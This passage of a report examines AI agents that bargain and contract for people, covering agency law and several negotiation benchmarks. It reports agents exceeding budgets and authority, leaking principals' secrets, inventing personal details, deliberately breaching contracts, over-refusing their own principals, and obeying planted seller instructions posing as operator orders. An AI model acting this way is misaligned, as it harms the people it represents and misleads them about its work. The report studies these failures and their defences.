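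These views lead to different results when an agent breaks its instructions. Suppose the firm's agent accepts a map data plan at $60 a month with a 12-month minimum, despite a $50 monthly limit. The seller doesn't know about the limit. The firm now faces a $720 bill for data worth $210.

| Approach | Does the contract bind the firm? | Who may bear the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is only a tool | Yes, unless ordinary contract law offers a way out | The firm, which may have a claim against the provider |
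| Courts borrow apparent authority | Yes, if the firm's own conduct made the seller reasonably believe the agent could agree | The firm if bound; otherwise the seller loses the sale |
| The provider is the firm's legal agent | Yes, if the provider had apparent authority or the firm ratifies the deal | The provider may have to compensate the firm, within the limits of its terms |
| The Model Law applies, with Article 8 | Yes, unless the firm could not have expected the action and the seller should have known this | The firm, unless it meets both conditions |

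If the firm has given the agent a company account and a payment card, the seller has good reason to believe the agent has authority, and the first two approaches produce the same result. They differ more when the agent shows no such signs of authority. A strict tool theory would still bind the firm, but under apparent authority the seller would have to point to something the firm itself had done, so sellers would have a reason to check an agent's mandate before accepting its order.

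None of these approaches helps with the original 12-month offer at $40 a month, which the agent could accept without disobeying its instructions. Agency law can shift the cost of an unauthorised deal, but a principal who gave incomplete instructions is usually bound by the deal that results.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts proposals for European law, issued model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. The rules start from the principle that an assistant's actions count as the consumer's, but they also require assistants to be designed so that consumers keep control over those contracts. These design requirements could prevent some unwise contracts that rules on authority would only deal with afterwards. The model rules remain proposals unless lawmakers adopt them.

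### Whose view of the terms counts

A court usually has to decide whether a customer had fair notice of a service's terms before it can hold the customer to them. Recent American decisions concern people who used the websites or apps themselves. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares several of these decisions. In one, a divided federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, held that an arbitration agreement did not bind a consumer because the link to the terms was too inconspicuous. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, decided in May 2026, a federal court in Pennsylvania found that some users had agreed to arbitration on a clickwrap screen, but that another user, who had seen only an earlier version without certain notices, had not.

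With an AI agent, there may be no human looking at the screen. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* raises the question of whether the user accepts the terms by setting up the agent or only when the agent clicks. If the set-up is the acceptance, the user may have agreed before the agent chose a seller. If the click is the acceptance, a court must decide whether notice to the software is enough. Statutes such as UETA make it easier to attribute the click to the user, but they do not settle which terms the click brought into the contract.

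The answer could remove a protection people now have. Small grey text at the bottom of a page may be too inconspicuous to bind a human shopper, but an agent that reads the page's code receives that text as clearly as the price. A seller could argue that the agent had full notice. A user could reply that the seller designed the page to hide the terms from people and should not benefit because the customer used an agent.

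## Language-model agents bargaining over price, in simulation and with real goods

A Kasbah agent could not go past its owner's limit, because the program compared every offer with that number before accepting. An agent built on a language model can bargain in ordinary language over anything people can describe, but it usually receives the limit as a sentence in its instructions, and nothing in its design forces it to obey that sentence.

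Early agents often didn't keep to the price limits they were given. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a single item, taking turns to make offers. In the first attempts, the agents compromised on their minimum price and sometimes treated it as a target. The researchers then added instructions saying that the minimum was absolute and that the agent would rather end the conversation than go even slightly below it. After that, the agents very rarely broke the limit.

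Later tests still spell the rule out. The instructions in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of price negotiation, forbid a buyer's agent to accept any price above its reservation value and give it a formula for its score:

*u*(*p*) = reservation value − *p* if the two sides agree on price *p*, and 0 if they do not

A buyer who values something at $70 and pays $75 scores −5, which is worse than walking away. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) calls an agent that never accepts such a deal "individually rational", a term from economics. An agent can meet this standard and still bind someone unwisely, because the standard ignores better offers elsewhere.

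### A benchmark with consumer goods

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested negotiations in which AI agents represented both the buyer and the seller. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products (electronic devices, vehicles and homes) and had OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate the wholesale costs. They gave both agents the retail price, but gave the wholesale cost only to the seller's agent and the buyer's budget only to the buyer's agent. They told each agent to get the best price it could, and to reject any deal above the budget (for the buyer's agent) or below the wholesale cost (for the seller's agent).

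The experiment used 50 of the products, drawn at random, and gave the buyer five budgets for each. If a laptop sells for $1,000 and costs the shop $700, the budgets are $1,200, $1,000, $850, $700 and $560. The $560 budget rules out any acceptable deal, since any price within it is below the shop's cost, so a good agent should refuse and leave.

Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba played both roles against each other and against themselves, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. The table shows how often each model broke its limit.

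| Model | As buyer: went over budget | As seller: sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

OpenAI's o3 bargained best, getting the largest discounts as a buyer and conceding the least as a seller, but it went over budget more than seven times as often as the small GPT-4o-mini. Models overspent only when given one of the three budgets below the retail price, so people with little money to spend ran the greatest risk of an agent overspending. The rates carry some measurement error because GPT-4o judged from the conversations what price the agents had reached and whether the buyer had accepted it.

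Some buyers' agents stayed within a $1,200 budget but paid more than the advertised price of $1,000 for a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models did this to some degree, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller's agent often asked early on how much the buyer could spend, got an answer even though the buyer's agent had been told to keep the budget private unless necessary, and then based its price on that figure. These agents bound their buyers unwisely, since the buyers could have had the same laptop at the advertised price.

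Other agents deadlocked, meaning they reached 30 rounds without an agreement or a refusal. This happened mostly to weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, whose agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a final one. Deadlock wastes only time and computing power and doesn't commit the principal to anything. But it comes from the same inability to walk away that leads other agents to accept a bad deal.

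Agents, including those running on capable models, also bargained less when the buyer could spend more. Averaged over all models, the discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budgets with the best and worst results. When the budget was at or above the retail price, agents tended to accept the first offer within it, although they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. Kasbah's card players had complained of much the same habit. A spending limit can therefore affect how hard an agent bargains as well as cap what it spends. A firm that raises its agent's cap from $50 to $70 a month, to be sure of getting map data, may end up paying more for the same plan.

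### What a weaker agent costs

Zhu and colleagues then compared pairs of unequal strength, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as the weak ones. They looked at 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, the buyer got 6.1% off the retail price. When a weak agent bought from a strong one, the discount fell to 3% to 5%, and the buyer paid 1% to 2% more. When a weak agent sold to a strong one, the discount rose to 11% to 17%, and the seller took in 7% to 14% less.

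The price the seller received fell by up to 14%, which the paper describes as the seller earning up to 14% less. The loss of profit is larger, because the seller still pays the wholesale cost. If that cost were 80% of the original price, a 14% fall in the price would remove about 70% of the profit. The averages also depend heavily on homes. The mean payment in these cases was about $1.4 million, far more than any laptop costs.

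Across the whole experiment, the seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. Switching buyers against a GPT-3.5 seller changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while switching sellers against a GPT-3.5 buyer changed it by up to 14.9. A better agent may therefore not win a customer concessions from a large service, because the service's choice of model, or its decision not to bargain, may matter more than the customer's choice of model.

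All nine models are now old, and few people would choose them as agents today. The list of failures has more lasting value than the scores, because later studies could look for the same failures in newer models.

### A supply contract and its equilibrium

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a harder bargain, in which a manufacturer's agent and a retailer's agent have to agree on both a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit costs 30 to make and retails for 60. The retailer knows whether demand will be high, at around 80 units, or low, at around 40. The manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and if they fail to agree, both get nothing.

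The range of acceptable payments depends on the quantity and the demand. With high demand, an order of 80 units brings the retailer about 4,560 on average, since a few units may stay unsold. The order costs the manufacturer 2,400, so any payment between those figures leaves both sides better off. With low demand, the same 80 units bring in only about 2,400, so a retailer who agreed to pay 3,000 for them would lose about 600.

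The two terms make this contract much more like an offer of access than haggling over a laptop is. A minimum period works like a minimum quantity. A firm that needs map data for three months but signs up for 12 is in the same position as a retailer with low demand that has ordered too much.

The study's benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a standard solution for games in which one side knows something the other does not. In such an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy, given what it believes about the other, and each revises its beliefs sensibly after seeing the other's moves. In this game, a retailer with high demand wants to pass for one with low demand so that it pays less. A manufacturer that moves first can therefore offer a contract that is attractive only if demand is high. A retailer with high demand accepts at once, while one with low demand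 refuses, which reveals its low demand, and makes a counter-offer that the manufacturer accepts in the second round. When the retailer moves first, its opening offer reveals the demand and the two agree immediately. Perfectly rational players would thus need 1.25 rounds on average.

Liang and Xu gave nine models all the formulas and probabilities, but not the equilibrium strategy. Across 9,840 negotiations, with several variations in the set-up, the models reached agreement in 98.9% of cases but were slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average. Their contracts achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit, before accounting for delay.

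The game reduces the value of delayed deals by giving each side a discount factor, δ. A profit agreed in round *t* is worth δ^(*t* − 1) of its original value. If δ is 0.9, a deal in round three keeps 81% of its value, and if δ is 0.4, it keeps 16%. On this measure, delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible joint profit, depending on how impatient the two sides were. Liang and Xu call the measure a stress test, because a round between two programs takes seconds. Few customers would care whether their agent needed one exchange or three to settle a subscription.

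Accepting a deal worse than no deal is a more serious failure. The agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money, but some classes of model followed these instructions better than others.

| Class | Models | Average rounds | Share of possible joint profit, ignoring delay | Negotiations in which one side accepted a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
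| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The best models took the most rounds, apparently because they kept bargaining for a better contract while weaker ones settled for an early offer. They also never accepted a loss, at least under these conditions. Zhu and colleagues found every model they tested accepting losses, but this had become rare in the mid-tier models of a later generation, which are cheaper to run than the flagships.

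GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B took part in both experiments. In the consumer benchmark they went over budget in 0.4% and 4.8% of cases, but the class of models they belong to accepted a loss in almost a fifth of supply negotiations. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in many ways, but harder arithmetic is a likely reason for the gap. A shopping agent has to check whether a price exceeds its budget, whereas a supply agent has to recalculate its limit for every quantity on offer, as the map-data buyer must for every minimum period. An agent that reliably respects a price cap may still be unreliable when the limit depends on a second term.

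For weaker models, Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that calculates the profit before the agent may accept an offer. Ordinary software can do this without error once someone supplies the formula, so the check would give a language-model agent the same firm limit that Kasbah's agents had.

### Who gets the larger share

A stronger model increased the joint profit, but its owner did not always get a larger share. Among models from the same company, the stronger one did get more. Against a GPT-5.2 manufacturer, a GPT-5.2 retailer got 37.9% of the profit and a GPT-5-mini retailer got 35.2%. Across companies, the maker of the model mattered more than its rank. When models played against themselves, the retailer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max, a flagship model, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to models from other companies.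 Customers therefore can't use general model rankings to judge how well an agent will bargain.

These shares come from one set of instructions, and the instructions had a large effect. The discount factors explained 90% of the differences in how the agents divided the profit. An agent that loses little by waiting can hold out for more, as bargaining theory predicts. Since the principal writes the instructions, Liang and Xu suggest treating the agent's patience as a setting the principal can choose. For example, a firm in a hurry could tell its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time.

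This might work less well outside the laboratory, because both agents in the experiment received both discount factors as facts. A real seller has no reason to believe a buyer's agent that says it is in no hurry, and can give its own agent the same instruction.

### Project Deal

Simulations cannot show whether real people would be satisfied with what their agents buy. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which the AI company's Claude models traded real belongings for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Each person talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and in what style. Claude's notes became the instructions for that person's agent. Every participant had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

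The agents then spent a week posting adverts, haggling and closing deals in one of the company's chat channels. They had no fixed protocol and could not consult their owners. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement for real use. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items. The deals totalled just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The owners met afterwards to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard, a folding bicycle and 19 ping-pong balls.

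Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which counted. Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone in that version and one other. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Participants did not know about this difference. Comparing the same people and items across versions shows how much the model mattered.

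| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly 12% to 13% of that to either a buyer or a seller. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. The effect on price is less certain than the effect on the number of deals because, although Anthropic assigned the models at random, the agents chose which deals to make. Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder.

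For buyers, the disadvantage was several times the 1% to 2% that Zhu and colleagues measured. This may be because both agents in their study knew a retail price, which anchored the bargaining. A used bicycle that needs repairs has no such price, so more depends on the negotiator. Access terms include both situations, since there is much more room to negotiate a large customer's quote than a published monthly fee.

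### Whether people noticed

Before revealing which of the four versions was real, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had done in each one and asked them to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

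Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support that well. The rankings are weaker evidence, because a 17 to 11 split among so few people is consistent with both no preference and a fairly strong preference for Opus.

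Even so, these participants were better placed to notice than most customers would be, because they saw four outcomes for the same belongings. Someone who sends one agent to sell one bicycle sees only the $38, and may reasonably think that fair for a bicycle in poor condition. Similarly, a subscription customer doesn't know what price another agent would have obtained. User complaints are therefore unlikely to reveal which agents bargain badly.

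Participants generally liked the experiment, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They were volunteers from an AI company, trading small items with colleagues and spending money they had just received. The agents had little reason to exploit one another, and results were worse in other experiments where counterparties tried to exploit the agents.

Two odd deals from the trading illustrate the risk of unwise agreements better than the averages do. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had correctly worked out his taste and stayed within its budget, but nobody had told it what he already owned. Another agent, arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, invented personal details, including a move to a new home. This did no harm between colleagues, but if an agent invented facts about a firm's size or intended use to get a cheaper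 plan, the firm might later find that it had obtained the service on false grounds.

### Project Swap and the effect of instructions

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books with one another. Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare this ranking with the one the agent would have made.

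The agent ranked a pair of books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, which Anthropic considers surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent agreed with its owner on about 27 of them, compared with about 22 if it had guessed. An agent that knows its owner's taste this roughly can trade skilfully and still get the wrong book. Anthropic likewise concludes that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

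Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. *Project Deal* had suggested the same. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell more often or pay less. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

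Other evidence suggests that instructions matter more. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, "warmer" agents got better results in an international competition between negotiating agents. Liang and Xu report that the competition included 182,812 negotiations, with instructions from 286 entrants. In their own experiment, the stated level of patience largely determined who got the profit.

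The findings may conflict less than they appear to. Competitors write their instructions to win, whereas Anthropic's employees mostly expressed a general attitude in a short interview. "Negotiate hard" adds little for a model that already bargains for a good price. But a discount factor changes the agent's objective, and a higher asking price changes its starting point. If so, a principal gains less from telling an agent how to behave than from giving it facts it could not otherwise have, such as how long a project will last or what the principal already owns.

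### Terms other than price

None of these experiments required an agent to read a contract. The table shows both what the agents could settle and what they knew about their principals' interests.

| Experiment | What the agents settled | What they knew about the principal's interests |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Price | A budget or a cost, and the retail price |
| Liang and Xu | Quantity and total payment | A complete formula for profit |
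| *Project Deal* | Which items to trade, and the price | An interview of under ten minutes |
| *Project Swap* | Which books to trade | A chat of about five minutes |

The most reassuring result is that flagship models accepted no losing contracts, but the agents in that experiment had the most information. They had a formula for calculating the profit or loss from any offer. The map-data firm gave its agent only a monthly price cap, so even an agent that followed its instructions perfectly could have accepted the 12-month offer. The experiments show that good models can respect a limit, but the customer still has to set one that covers all the terms that matter.

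An agent can also fail to find the relevant terms in a long document. In these tests, every number that affected the outcome appeared in the instructions or in the other side's offer. In a real agreement, the minimum period may be in the eleventh section of a document linked from the price page, and an agent that never finds it cannot put it into a formula. Models did well with two clearly stated numbers, but the tests didn't measure how often they would find the second number in 40 pages of text.

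These experiments did not test renewal, because every deal ended once the agents agreed. The retailer bought one batch, and the bicycle was sold once. A subscription can keep costing money after the agent has finished its task, perhaps when no running agent has a record of the cancellation date. To test for this, researchers would have to follow a simulated customer for a year after the sale and add up what the customer paid.

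Liability clauses are even harder to score. Suppose a cap on the seller's liability leaves the firm with an uncovered loss of $20,000 in one year out of 1,000. On average the clause costs $20 a year, less than many differences in price. But a small firm might not survive the loss, and in practice nobody knows the true odds. *TERMS-Bench* can mark an agent down for paying $5 too much because the right answer is in its instructions, but even lawyers who have read a liability cap may disagree about the right answer.

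The experiments also assume that the other side will bargain, which most online services won't do. Skill at haggling doesn't help an agent when the terms are fixed. The agent needs to compare offers and leave when none is good enough. In the consumer benchmark, each buyer's agent faced only one seller, so it never had to compare offers, and the weaker models in particular sometimes failed to leave. Researchers could test both abilities with existing methods by replacing the seller's agent with sets of fixed offers in which the lowest monthly price comes with the longest minimum period. Some sets should contain no offer worth accepting.

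## Magentic Marketplace and counterparties that set out to exploit an agent

Real counterparties may lie about themselves, put pressure on an agent or try to take control of it, whereas the sellers in most bargaining experiments only wanted a good price. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test such tactics. Agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other.

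Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If that average is $20, the value is $40, and a suitable order at $18 gains the customer $22. An order at $12 from a restaurant without the outdoor seating loses $12, because the customer has paid for something that doesn't meet the need.

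The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some small open models. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the commercial models still beat a simple rule that bought the cheapest matching menu without checking the other requirements.

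### The first acceptable offer

Agents rarely waited to compare proposals. They chose the first one they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market (60% against 13.3%). Kasbah's agents also tended to take the first proposal they received.

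Taking the first offer does harm only when a later one is better, and there is indirect evidence that this happened. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses. The researchers suspect that the longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept their proposals because those arrived early.

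A seller can exploit this habit of favoring the first proposal by replying quickly. Published access terms don't arrive as timed proposals, so the nearest equivalent would be a preference for whichever service's page the agent opens first. The experiment did not test that. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats a model's preferences as measurable only if the model gets past the first-proposal effect.

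### What dishonest sellers gained

In another experiment, some businesses put false or manipulative text in their own descriptions. The table gives the results as a baseline for 2025.

| Seller's tactic | Models that largely resisted | Models that paid the dishonest seller more |
|---|---|---|
| False credentials, such as invented awards | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Especially GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B |
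| Invented popularity and reviews | The same three | Especially GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B |
| Pressure, through alarming claims about competitors | The same three | The weaker models as a group, to varying degrees |
| Planted instructions, written to look like orders from the system's operator | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often with every payment; Gemini 2.5 Flash to some extent |

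Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these tactics almost completely, yet in some conditions it took the first proposal every time. An agent that is hard to deceive can still accept an offer without comparing it with others. The sellers in the experiment followed fixed scripts, whereas real sellers could watch which descriptions attract agents and keep adjusting them.

Later tests measured the harm in money. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one product's description. Choosing that product costs the buyer nothing extra when prices are equal, so how often a model picks it is a poor measure of harm. The researchers therefore raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The sentence's "price-equivalent" is the smallest premium *g* for which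 *S*(*g*), the product's share of choices at that premium, is at most 1/2.

The experiment included 113,472 trials with seven models and alternated the order of the products because models favoured the first one shown. At equal prices, each of six kinds of sentence led models to choose the product it accompanied at least 95% of the time, but their effects were equivalent to price differences of 1.6% to 21.4%. For $100 headphones, that is a hidden surcharge of $1.60 to $21.40.

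Some of these premiums may be reasonable, since a genuine best-seller may be a better product. But one of the largest depended on whether the description said that nine in ten buyers keep the product or that one in ten return it. These mean the same thing, so a buyer who pays extra because of the wording gets nothing for the money. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and the results differed widely between models.

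Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, tested newer models as buyers. Its bargaining task scores buyers by their share of the range between the two sides' limits. If the buyer would pay up to $70 and the seller would accept $40, a deal at $67 scores (70 − 67) / (70 − 40), or 0.1. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always reached a deal, but usually scored at or near zero. The seller always opened above the buyer's limit, so an agent that stopped bargaining as soon as the price became acceptable got the worst acceptable price.

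Instructions to check all sources and advocate for the user raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12, which would be worth $3.60 in this example. Scores stayed about the same when the seller's agent also tried to manipulate the buyer's agent, because they were already so low that they could not fall much further.

### Why language models are exposed

A Kasbah agent could receive only a few fixed messages, so a seller had no way to send it an order. A language model can read any terms written in prose, but this also exposes it to instructions hidden in them. It reads the principal's instructions, the counterparty's messages and any web pages as one long text. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to give some parts priority. But models learn this priority from examples, and nothing in their design guarantees that they will follow the principal and ignore an order in a seller's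 message.

A second problem comes from training, which rewards models for being helpful to the person they are talking to, usually also the person they serve. Li and Shi argue that this teaches a model to give way to whoever is speaking, which makes it disloyal when the speaker is a counterparty. They did not test this cause separately, but they cite Anthropic's experience with two models. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, found that this had contributed to dishonest behaviour, and removed that training for Opus 4.8. The new model was more honest, but also "more susceptible to scammers" and worse at negotiating.

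### Loyalty to one party among several

Li and Shi's June 2026 benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 conversations in which an agent has a private briefing from its principal and another model plays the counterparty. An agent can fail by leaking a secret in conversation, writing it into an advert or email, giving in to pressure, hinting that its principal is in a hurry, or exposing a third person. Refusing the principal's own legitimate requests also counts as harm, so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything.

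Nine of the 13 models did harm in less than 20% of trials. The rate was 71% for GPT-5 and 75% for Qwen3.5-27B, two of the models that refuse too broadly.

Li and Shi then added seven rules to the agent's instructions. For example, the agent should treat a stranger's claims of urgency as a bargaining tactic, should not name the subject it declines to discuss, and should never make an offer exactly at the principal's limit. In single runs, the rules cut harm by Qwen3-32B from 25% to 12%, but raised it from 44% to 76% for GPT-5-mini, which already refused too much. The rules also made agents suspicious of their own principals. In 12 conversations designed to check for this, the agent wrongly refused its principal nine times. Labelling each message with the kind of person the agent was addressing reduced the wrongful refusals to three.

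Li and Shi also tried several kinds of training and concluded that there is a structural trade-off between leaking and over-refusing, so reducing one increases the other. Later evidence on this is mixed.

### Secrecy and consent under pressure

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) gives the agent a principal it can consult. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, combines each of 252 situations, such as refund claims, medical bills and used-goods sales, with seven kinds of counterparty behaviour, making 1,764 scenarios. The principal sets a limit and a range of offers that the agent must check before accepting. In 30% of situations the principal tightens the limit partway through, and in 10% of scenarios the only right outcome is to walk away.

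A program controls the counterparty's concessions. If the agent reveals its limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and stays there. In one conversation, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165, but added that the customer would complain if they couldn't agree on at least $145. The provider then paid $145.

Liu tested 17 open models on 1,435 of the scenarios. A "faithful success" required the right outcome without breaking the principal's limit, exceeding the agent's authority or revealing a secret. The models achieved this in 6% to 75% of scenarios, while a simple program written to be careful did so in 92%. The models revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of scenarios, and in 2% to 23% they made a deal or shared a document without the approval they needed. Of 13,755 agreements, 48% involved at least one breach, so a completed deal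 is poor evidence that an agent served its principal well. When the principal had tightened the limit, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

The table compares six tactics with a cooperative counterparty in the same situations.

| Counterparty's tactic | Change in scenarios with a breach | Change in faithful success |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | +16 points | −12 points |
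| Very low opening offer and slow concessions | +6 | −7 |
| Pretext for requesting private information | +4 | −3 |
| Falsely claiming that an offer is final | +3 (may be chance) | −9 |
| False urgency | +1 (may be chance) | 0 |
| Invented law or company policy | 0 | +1 (may be chance) |

Urgency and invented rules, both familiar ways to pressure people, barely affected these models. Planted instructions did the most damage on average, though they weren't the most damaging tactic for nine of the 17 models. Liu tested no leading commercial model and ran the open ones with little or no reasoning, so the best agents available would probably do better than these models did.

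Liu also measured how much a leak worsens the deal, on a scale where 0 is a deal at the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get. For a map-data buyer with a limit of $70 and a best possible price of $50, a deal at $55 scores 0.75. The careful program averaged 0.70, but scored zero once Liu added one sentence revealing its limit. For two of the language models, the same sentence lowered the score by about 0.3 in negotiations where the model had not already leaked its limit and still reached a deal. These losses are a worst case, because the scripted counterparty always uses what it learns, while current language models often fail to.

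Agents defend themselves better when the other side openly cheats. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), customer and supplier agents carried out contracts written in ordinary prose. When a counterparty broke the contract immediately, the agents stopped cooperating in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. But they also broke contracts, and 93.6% of the customer agents' breaches appeared deliberate in a preliminary analysis of their reasoning. Outside a game, the person an agent represents could be liable for such a breach even if they didn't know about it.

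### Training against leaks and manipulation

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tried to train loyalty into models directly. They generated 10,298 examples of bargaining, complaints, applications and advice. During training on leaks, a second model plays the opponent. It sees the agent's reply but not the principal's file, and tries to work out the private facts. The agent's reward is

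reward = progress on the task − 0.5 × leakage

Leakage is the share of private facts that the opponent can recover, weighted by importance. Suppose a map-data buyer has three secrets: its budget (weight 3), its project's end date (weight 2) and its lack of alternatives (weight 1). A reply that reveals the budget and weakly hints at the date (0.33) has a leakage of (3 + 0.66) / 6, or 0.61. If that reply makes full progress on the task, it scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.61, or about 0.70. A reply that leaks nothing but makes two-thirds of the progress scores 0.67. A reply that leaks secrets can therefore score higher than a more discreet one, so a customer with much to lose might want a penalty weight above 0.5.

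A separate part of the training used examples with false endorsements, made-up urgency and similar material. It rewarded the agent for making the decision the genuine evidence supported.

| Model | Leakage | Progress on the task | Right decision despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before and after training | 57.7% → 19.0% | 52.5% → 59.5% | 53.7% → 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.1% → 62.8% | 58.6% → 71.3% |
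| Marin-8B, before and after training | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.5% → 62.5% | 51.6% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 19.3% | 65.0% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without this training | 11.3% | 65.8% | 87.9% |

After training, the small models kept secrets about as well as much larger ones but were still easier to mislead. Claude Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to scammers than its predecessor, but it had the best record on manipulation of the models in the table. Huang and colleagues also checked whether the trained agents had started lying instead of leaking secrets. At most 3.1% of replies contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training.

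Two of the trained models kept more than 80% of their improvement on leaks when they faced an opponent they had not trained with. On PrincipalBench, though, Qwen3-4B leaked in 12.0% of trials before training and 10.2% after, a difference of about two trials in 108. Its wrongful refusals fell more, from 41.7% of trials to 11.1%.

This result bears on Li and Shi's claim of a structural trade-off but does not settle it. The trained model leaked and over-refused less often than their Qwen3-8B model, which leaked in 12.0% of trials and over-refused in 29.6%. But the best version of their Llama-3.1-8B model leaked less (6.5%) and over-refused slightly more (13.9%) than the trained model, which is consistent with a trade-off. Still, training made Qwen3-4B refuse less often without making it leak more.

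### Defences and what they cost

The surest way to keep a limit secret would be not to tell the agent. A separate program could hold the number and answer only whether the agent may accept a particular offer. The agent could then no longer reveal the number, but it would find it harder to plan its bargaining, and a counterparty could still search for the limit by making repeated offers. These studies measured how much a leaked limit costs, but not how well this arrangement works.

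Liu tested a program that blocks unauthorised deals with one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The program stopped nearly all such deals but did not keep the agent from leaking secrets, because it did not read the agent's messages. To prevent leaks, a filter between the two agents would have to recognise secrets in ordinary language, including hints and paraphrases, without blocking the facts needed for a deal.

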